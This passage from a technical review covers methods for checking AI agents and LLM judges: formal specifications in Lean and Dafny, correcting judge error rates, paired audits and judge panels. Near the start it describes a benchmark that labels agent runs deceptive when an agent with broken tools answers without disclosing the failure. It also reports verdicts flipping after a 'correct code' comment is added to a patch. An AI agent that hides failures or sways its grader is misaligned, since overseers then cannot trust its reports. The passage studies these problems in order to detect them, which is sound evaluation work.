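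According to the appendix, the Deceivers labels are based on the experiment's design. A run with broken tools counts as deceptive if the agent gives a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. FormalJudge applied almost exactly this rule to the PDF case, while the direct judge had to decide what "deceptive" meant. Much of the 28-point improvement on this benchmark may therefore come from having the definition. Giving the direct judge the same definition would test this.

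The researchers also varied the judge's size and the language of the specification. On Deceivers, a judge with only 7 billion parameters stayed above 90% accuracy when judging runs by a 72-billion-parameter agent. The accuracy of the other methods fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. But the concern about the definition applies to these results too.

In the language comparison, agents revised their work after feedback in plain language, Python or Dafny. Dafny worked best for Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. This result is little evidence about the accuracy of the verdicts, because the comparison tests how well an agent uses feedback and the agent could read the specification it had violated.

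Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to translation and extraction. Their introductory example contains a translation error. The user asks for a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival, but the formula only requires check-in on or after that day. It correctly rejects the booking in the example, which starts a day early, but it would accept one that starts three days late.

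### Checking an agent's plan in Lean

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean mainly to check workflows, the written plans of an agent's steps and the information passed between them. A language model lists what each step needs and should produce. Lean then checks that earlier steps supply everything a later step needs. In one faulty workflow, the step that tests a bug fix needs information from the step that wrote the fix but can't see the earlier conversation.

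The proof assumes that each step does its job whenever it has what it needs, so an agent can still fail even if its workflow passes. After a run, the system can check the trajectory against each step's conditions. Lean or another program checks the precise conditions, and an LLM judge checks the rest, such as whether there is enough evidence that a fix is comprehensive.

Five models scored higher on average with workflows that had passed Lean's check than with workflows that had failed it. The tests covered two domains, each with three passing and three failing workflows. On 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, the models averaged 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers, they averaged 36.6% with the passing workflows and 27.5% with the failing ones.

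The benchmarks' own scoring determined these success rates, so they were independent of Lean. The sample of three workflows of each kind is very small, but a repair experiment supports the result. When the researchers restored the missing conversation in a failing software workflow, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's rose from 48% to 60%.

They also had GPT-5.5 score the same workflows from similar descriptions and requirements. The last column gives the AUROC, calculated from the published scores, for distinguishing workflows that passed Lean's check from those that failed.

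| Task | GPT-5.5's scores, passed Lean | GPT-5.5's scores, failed Lean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper understanding | 7, 6, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.78 |
| Software | 2, 0, 8 | 4, 5, 8 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.5 mostly agreed with Lean on paper understanding but not on software. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that it often missed information that the steps needed but the workflow didn't state. But with three workflows of each kind, even a perfect split in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten.

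This comparison also uses Lean's verdict as its reference, so the scores measure how far the two methods agree, not which is right. The researchers report, however, that GPT-5.5's scores for the software workflows poorly matched the workflows' actual success.

### How often the specification is wrong

The error rate depends heavily on what the model has to translate. In *Lean4Agent*, 36 of the 1,460 conditions (2.5%) in 12 manually reviewed workflows were wrong, all of them too weak. Correcting them changed none of Lean's verdicts. Most of the conditions were simple, for example that a variable contains a list, but the errors still averaged three per workflow.

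Writing complete specifications for programs is much harder. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a requirement and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote specifications, and a verifier tried to prove that the programs met them. The study used 500 correct and 903 wrong programs from programming contests.

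| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Youden index | Wrong programs with a correct specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 0.22 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 0.08 | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 0.05 | 24.6% |

This method rarely passes wrong programs, but it rejects most correct ones. A failed proof often means only that the specification was unusable or the verifier couldn't finish the proof. GPT-5.5's specifications led to successful proofs for 5 of the 172 correct programs with nested loops. A method that reasons in natural language predicted correctness better overall.

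GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that let wrong programs pass, and 27 of these described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior. The classification is approximate. It left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, some of which may be correct, and it agreed moderately with human labels (Cohen's kappa 0.51 to 0.57). The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the results may understate what these models can do.

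### Checking the translation

A solver can find some faults in a specification without information about what the user meant. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes checks for rules that contradict each other, rules that can never apply and rules that add nothing. The reversed refund rule would pass these checks as long as it didn't conflict with another rule. The system also compares several translations of the same sentence, and persistent disagreement between them suggests that the sentence is ambiguous. For the refund rule, this might reveal that the 24 hours could start at either the order or the payment.

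Translating a specification back into English can reveal that it doesn't mean the same thing as the requirement. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes the specification without having seen the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the first model described the specification as removing the last.

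A test of back-translation used 180 faithful and 182 defective pairs of requirements and Dafny specifications. All the defective specifications had passed Dafny's verifier. Back-translation reached a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a model that saw the requirement and specification together. That model reached 88.9% when given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. With a stronger judge, a variant of back-translation had no advantage over a single call with the list (95.3% against 95.6%). Most of the errors were planted, and the specifications were short, so longer ones may be harder to check.

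A team should also try each specification on a few runs whose verdicts it already knows. Run B would expose the reversed refund rule, and a cancellation after exactly 24 hours would show whether the translation counts that time as within the limit. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalising the tau2-bench airline and retail policies took a few hours each, but an audit of the results led its developers to correct some specifications and add missing ones. After such corrections, the team needs new runs to measure the error rate.

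### Which requirements suit a solver

Rules about amounts, dates, permissions and the order of actions suit a solver well, because the log often already contains the relevant facts. *MANTRA* (2026) uses written manuals to build checks of this kind for sequences of tool calls. A solver can also check some properties of code, such as whether a sorting function returns the same items in increasing order. If the specification left out "the same items", a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

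Readability is harder to formalise. A team could limit functions to 50 lines, but a short function can still be unreadable. The maintainers' intent may be precise, but if it isn't in the issue or the code, a model can only guess at it.

Many requirements combine parts that a program can check with parts that need judgment. Suppose an agent must warn a customer before it shares a file containing personal data. A program can check the order of events, but a person or a model has to read the text to decide whether the data is personal and whether a sentence counts as a warning. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits requirements into small parts and translates only those that are formally verifiable. A team that splits requirements this way and uses a model to extract facts, such as whether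 data is personal, should measure how accurately the model extracts each one, just as it would measure an LLM judge.

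## Correcting judge scores and deciding between two versions

An agent's judged success rate usually differs from its true one, but a team can estimate the true rate if it knows how often the judge passes failed work and how often it fails successful work. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for the same problem in epidemiology, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

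### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The correction starts from the relation between the judged and true rates that Collot and colleagues wrote out:

judged rate = false acceptance rate + Youden index × true rate

Subtracting the false acceptance rate from both sides and dividing by the Youden index gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate − false acceptance rate) / Youden index

In the example with 100 patches, the judged rate is 74%, the false acceptance rate is 50% and the Youden index is 0.40, so the formula gives (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.60, the true rate. Subtracting 0.50 removes the 50 points that even an agent with no correct patches would score, and dividing by 0.40 scales the remaining 24 points up to 60.

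The two error rates are themselves estimates from labelled patches, and dividing by the Youden index magnifies their uncertainty. Suppose a team measures the error rates on those 100 patches and uses them to correct a judged rate of 74% on 1,000 new ones. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use has three parts:

- from the judged rate, 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000 = 0.00019
- from the false acceptance rate, 0.40² × 0.50 × 0.50 / 40 = 0.00100
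- from the false rejection rate, 0.60² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 60 = 0.00054

The square root of their sum is about 0.042, and dividing that by 0.40 gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 80%. Judging more patches would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

If the 100 labelled patches come from the same agent, counting the correct ones gives 60%, with an interval of about 50% to 70%. That is half as wide as the interval for the corrected judge score. With a judge this weak, the correction saves labelling only if the team can reuse the judge's error rates for later versions.

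With few labels, the formula can return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. On one catalogue, one error rate was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction recovered none of them.

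The correction magnifies errors much less when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 87% of the similar ones and 97% of the dissimilar ones, so its Youden index was 0.84 and the correction multiplied any error by about 1.2.

### Applying the old correction to a new version

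Suppose a new version of the agent also writes 60 correct patches out of 100, but its wrong patches are more convincing, so the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 50%. The judge accepts 54 correct patches and 24 wrong ones, for a judged rate of 78%. The raw score rises by 4 points although the agent hasn't improved. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.70, which increases the false gain from 4 points to 10.

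The error grows because the correction divides every extra judged point by the Youden index, here 0.4, and so counts it as 2.5 points of real improvement. That conversion is right for points that come from correct patches, but here all 4 extra points come from the judge's leniency, and the correction turns them into 10. With an index of 0.8 they would become 5, and with an index of 0.2 they would become 20.

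The old correction can still be better than the raw scores when the two versions are far apart. The next table assumes that the judge accepts 60% of the new version's wrong patches in both cases.

| True gain | Gain in raw scores | Gain with the old correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| 20 points | 10 points | 25 points |

When the true gain is 20 points, the raw scores show only half of it, and the corrected scores are closer to the true gain. But few teams need a correction to notice an improvement that large. The correction does the most harm when the two versions are similar in quality, which is also when it is hardest to decide between them.

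*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real verdicts. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
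| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Same correction for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the shared correction puts the worse model 33 points ahead with high confidence. Correcting each model separately removes this false confidence but makes the interval too wide to be useful.

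In biology, the judge's Youden index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a warning against using one correction for both models. In mathematics, the indices were 0.40 and 0.52, and the confidence interval for their difference included zero, so a team comparing them would have found no clear evidence that the judge treated the two models differently. The shared correction still produced a significant difference between two models that were practically tied. Similar error rates on a labelled sample are therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction when the versions are close.

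### Twenty pairs of agent versions

Li tested the same practice on coding agents. Before collecting the main verdicts, he chose 20 pairs of configurations, one older and one newer, from the 35 mini-SWE-agent submissions. Twelve pairs were model upgrades, and the others changed the reasoning effort, the scaffold or the model variant. For each pair, he made one release decision based on the tests and one based on each of the three judges. He counted the newer configuration as better or worse if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and otherwise counted the comparison as inconclusive. The tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs and were inconclusive in the other eleven.

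The judges ranked the full set of agents well. Their Kendall correlations with the test results were between 0.71 and 0.79, so, ignoring ties, a judge and the tests agreed on the order of about 86% to 90% of all pairs of agents. But most of those pairs are far apart in score, while half of the 20 version pairs differed by less than five points.

| Judge | Release decisions that differed from the tests' | Mean error, raw scores | Mean error, old version's correction |
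|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

GPT-6 Sol had by far the lowest false acceptance rate of the three, but its raw scores gave the largest error in comparisons. A low false acceptance rate doesn't help much in comparing two versions if the rate changes from one to the other.

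Of the 11 decisions that differed, eight were in favor of an upgrade that the tests could not establish, and three missed an upgrade that the tests detected. In one pair, both the scaffold and the configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed. The difference was −0.4 points (−5.2 to +4.4) on the tests, but +8.0 when judged by GPT-5 mini and +9.6 when judged by GPT-6 Sol, both with intervals above zero.

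These eight aren't necessarily mistakes. In six of them the new version also did better on the tests, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no judge confidently preferred a clearly worse version. That did happen on tau-bench, where GPT-6 Sol ranked two agents in the wrong order. The exact count also changes easily, since leaving out the empty patches raises it from 11 to 13.

The real judges disagreed with the tests on 11 of 60 release decisions (18.3%), fewer than a fairer judge, whose errors don't depend on the agent, would have. Li simulated such a judge by again shuffling the verdicts within each issue and test outcome, and it disagreed with the tests on 32.7% of release decisions.

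The averages suggest why. On average, the newer versions did about 6 points better on the tests. Li's figures imply that a judge with the same overall accuracy, but no bias towards either version, would have shown a gain of only about 2 points, because a weak judge makes every difference look smaller. Such a judge would miss many real upgrades. The real judges showed a gain of about 9 points. Their extra leniency towards the newer version more than offset this effect, so they missed fewer real upgrades but declared some that the tests couldn't confirm. A low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is fair, especially when most of the new versions in the test are better.

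Reusing the old version's error rates raised the mean error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%. The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied errors by about three to five.

Part of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction also multiplies. But noise alone doesn't explain the result, because reusing the old error rates made the mean error 5.2 times as large for the real judges and only 1.7 times as large for the simulated judge. The increase also varies by judge. In an incomplete set of verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On average, though, the correction made comparisons worse in all three of Li's datasets, including the web-agent runs with expert labels.

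Some teams periodically have the judge rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs, which shows whether the provider has changed the judge. Those outputs come from old agents, so teams still need labels on the new version's work to learn how the judge treats it.

### The paired audit

Once a team has labels for the new version, it can estimate the difference between the versions directly. In a paired audit, the team gets reference labels for both versions on the same random sample of tasks. Prediction-powered inference makes the estimate more precise by also using the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks.

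1. Run both versions on the same pool of tasks and have the judge assess every output.
2. Score each task by the judge's verdicts: +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old version passes, and 0 if the judge treats both alike. The average over the pool is the judged difference.
3. Draw tasks at random from the pool and obtain reference labels for both versions on each. Don't pick the tasks that look interesting.
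4. Score the sampled tasks in the same way with the reference labels.
5. Combine the three averages:

estimate = labelled difference in the sample + weight × (judged difference in the pool − judged difference in the sample)

6. Calculate a confidence interval and compare it with the smallest improvement that would justify a release.

In this invented example, an audit samples 80 tasks from a pool of 250. The old version solves 48 of the 80 and the new one solves 50. Only the new version succeeds on 8 tasks, and only the old one succeeds on 6, so the labelled difference is 2 / 80 = 2.5 percentage points. The judge passes 59 of the old version's outputs on the same tasks and 67 of the new version's, a judged difference of 10 points. Over the whole pool, the judged difference is 8 points.

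The difference in the brackets is 8 − 10 = −2 points, which suggests that the random sample happened to contain slightly more tasks on which the new version looks good. The estimate is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 points with a weight of 1, and 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1 points with a weight of 0.2.

The judge in this example clearly overrates the new version, but that doesn't bias the estimate. The error inflates both the pool average and the sample average, by the same amount on average, so it cancels on average when one is subtracted from the other. This holds no matter how the judge's errors depend on the agent, as long as the sample is random and the team doesn't choose the weight after seeing how it changes the result.

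The original form of prediction-powered inference uses a weight of 1. A later form, PPI++, uses the weight that should make the interval narrowest. If the judge's verdicts are poor predictors of the true differences, the weight moves towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels alone. This is a big advantage over the Rogan-Gladen correction, which divides by a number close to zero when the judge is weak.

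PPI++ can also be wrong when the judge is bad. In Fiedler's biology comparison with Mistral Large, it got the direction right but estimated the difference at +14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true value of 4.8.

#### How much labelling the judge saves

On Li's version pairs, PPI++ with 80 labelled tasks narrowed the average interval by only about 5%, from 14.9 points using the labels alone to 14.2 points. A fixed weight of 1 widened it to 19.8 points because it added more noise from the judge than it removed. Intervals from the labels alone and from PPI++ both contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge's own intervals.

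Two versions of an agent solve mostly the same tasks, and a task that both solve or both fail doesn't help show which is better. The judge helps only if it can identify the tasks where the outcomes differ. Let *r* be the correlation between the judged and true differences, task by task. In a large pool, the best possible weight multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 − *r*²). The median *r* in Li's pairs was 0.21, which would narrow the interval by about 2%, though some pairs did better. A judge would need an *r* of about 0.71 to halve the number of labels needed.

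Using the labels on tasks where the judge's two verdicts differed didn't help. That design gave an interval 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than a random sample gave with no judge. For web agents, the judges' verdicts followed the true differences more closely, and the saving was larger, at 13%.

#### How many tasks to label

The number of tasks depends on how often the two versions' outcomes differ and on the smallest gain the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate requirement is:

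tasks = 7.85 × (share of tasks with different outcomes − gain²) × (1 − *r*²) / gain²

Suppose the two versions' outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and the true gain is 5 points. The formula gives a sample size of about 778 tasks without a judge (*r* = 0) and about 613 with a judge whose *r* is 0.46, the median for web agents.

These numbers apply when the team wants to know how the versions will compare on future tasks. If it only wants to know which version is better on the benchmark itself, it needs fewer labelled tasks, because labelling all of them would settle the question. For a pool of 300 tasks, Li calculates that labelling about 217 is enough without a judge and 202 with one. But a few hundred tasks can't reliably show that a five-point gain will carry over to new work.

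When Li chose the weight from an audit of 20 labelled tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 89.5% of the time. He suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum, with intervals based on Student's t-distribution, which are wider for small samples.

A team that has trustworthy tests for every task should run them on both versions and skip the audit. The audit makes sense when labelling requires experts. Even then, the judge may be most useful before labelling starts, for deciding which versions are promising enough to justify the experts' time.

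### Panels of judges

Having several models vote seems cheaper than collecting labels. Voting reduces errors only if each judge is right more often than wrong on the kind of output in question and the judges make their mistakes on different outputs.

If three judges each pass 30% of wrong patches and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote passes only about 22%. If they all make their mistakes on the same patches, the majority still passes 30%. If each judge passes 66% of wrong patches, roughly the median for Gemini and GPT-5 mini in Li's study, a majority vote of three independent judges passes 73%, which is worse than one judge.

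Neither condition held in *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92% of it valid. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

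If 14 judges each missed 75% of the invalid comments independently, about 2% of those comments would get past all 14. The actual share was 26% or 29% (the paper gives both figures), and no voting rule can catch these comments because every judge accepted them.

Jain and colleagues compared three ways of using the panel to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 points.

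Under **majority vote**, a comment counted as valid if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid. The method's largest error was 14.8 points, but much of this came from missing verdicts, since 9.7% of the judges' answers were malformed or didn't match the feedback. After the researchers repaired most of these answers, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

The **minority veto** rejected a comment if at least 4 judges called it invalid. It was less sensitive to missing verdicts, and its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points. But it caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, though this was more than the 19.2% caught by the majority vote.

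The veto estimated the totals well because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. With 92.5% of comments valid, it wrongly rejected about 4 in every 100 comments and wrongly accepted about 5. If only half of the comments had been valid, the same error rates on valid and invalid comments would have produced an estimate of about 82% valid. The threshold of 4 also came from the labelled data, so a team would need its own labels to choose one.

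**Regression correction** estimated the error rates of all 14 judges and the quality of all 14 models together. The researchers chose the values that best fit the full table of verdicts while staying close to the expert labels. When they used labels for five models and predicted the sixth, the error averaged 1.2 points.

The average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six labelled models had almost the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's share from the median of the other five, without using any judges, would have given an average error of about 1.8 points. The 1.2 is also an average over models, so it isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is a worst case. The most important problem is that the method assumes a judge's error rates are the same for every model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that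 this is a strong assumption, and it was badly wrong for Li's coding agents.

Li's own panels had mixed results. On SWE-bench, all three judges were more lenient towards the stronger agents, so a majority vote kept that bias. The vote's mean error was 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges, though averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the error to 3.0. On tau-bench, three judges favoured Claude, while the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, favoured GPT-4o. Requiring three of the four judges to pass a conversation cut the error to 2.7 points on the airline tasks and 0.5 on the retail tasks.

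The rule for ties mattered a lot on tau-bench. When Li counted two-to-two splits as passes instead, the panel exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points. Without labels, a team couldn't have known which rule to use, or whether its judges' biases would cancel. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) also tested larger panels and found no clear case where they gave more consistent verdicts than a single judge.

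A veto can still be sensible for screening risky changes, where a false rejection does little harm. Calling extra judges is harder to justify for comparing versions. On SWE-bench, averaging three judges' verdicts raised the value of each label in a paired audit by about 15% in the ideal case, compared with 8% for a single judge.

### What to report

A reader can assess a judged comparison only if the report gives the judge's errors on both versions. The table lists what to include, using the invented audit above as an example.

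| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Exact model name, settings and dates of all calls |
| Prompt and input | Full prompt; the judge saw the issue and the patch, but no comments, author or final message |
| Unusable verdicts | 3 of 500, counted as rejections |
| Reference labels | Repository tests, with two engineers reviewing disputed cases |
| Error rates, old version | False acceptance 50% (16 of 32), false rejection 10% (5 of 48) |
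| Error rates, new version | False acceptance 73% (22 of 30), false rejection 10% (5 of 50) |
| Flip rates | 10 of 100 verdicts changed on an identical rerun; 36 of 200 changed after adding a "correct code" comment, 30 of them towards acceptance |
| Audit size | 80 tasks drawn at random from 250, with labels for both versions |
| Raw judged difference | +8 points |
| Estimated difference | +2.1 points (95% interval roughly −5 to +9), from PPI++ with a weight of 0.2 |
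| Decision | Inconclusive |

Results should include the counts behind the error rates and a note on what the interval covers. This interval applies to the 250 tasks in the pool, and an interval for future tasks would be wider.

A report that uses a Rogan-Gladen correction should name the agent whose outputs were used to estimate the judge's error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting the Youden index for each version and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. When the index is low or differs between versions, he advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimate that looks best.
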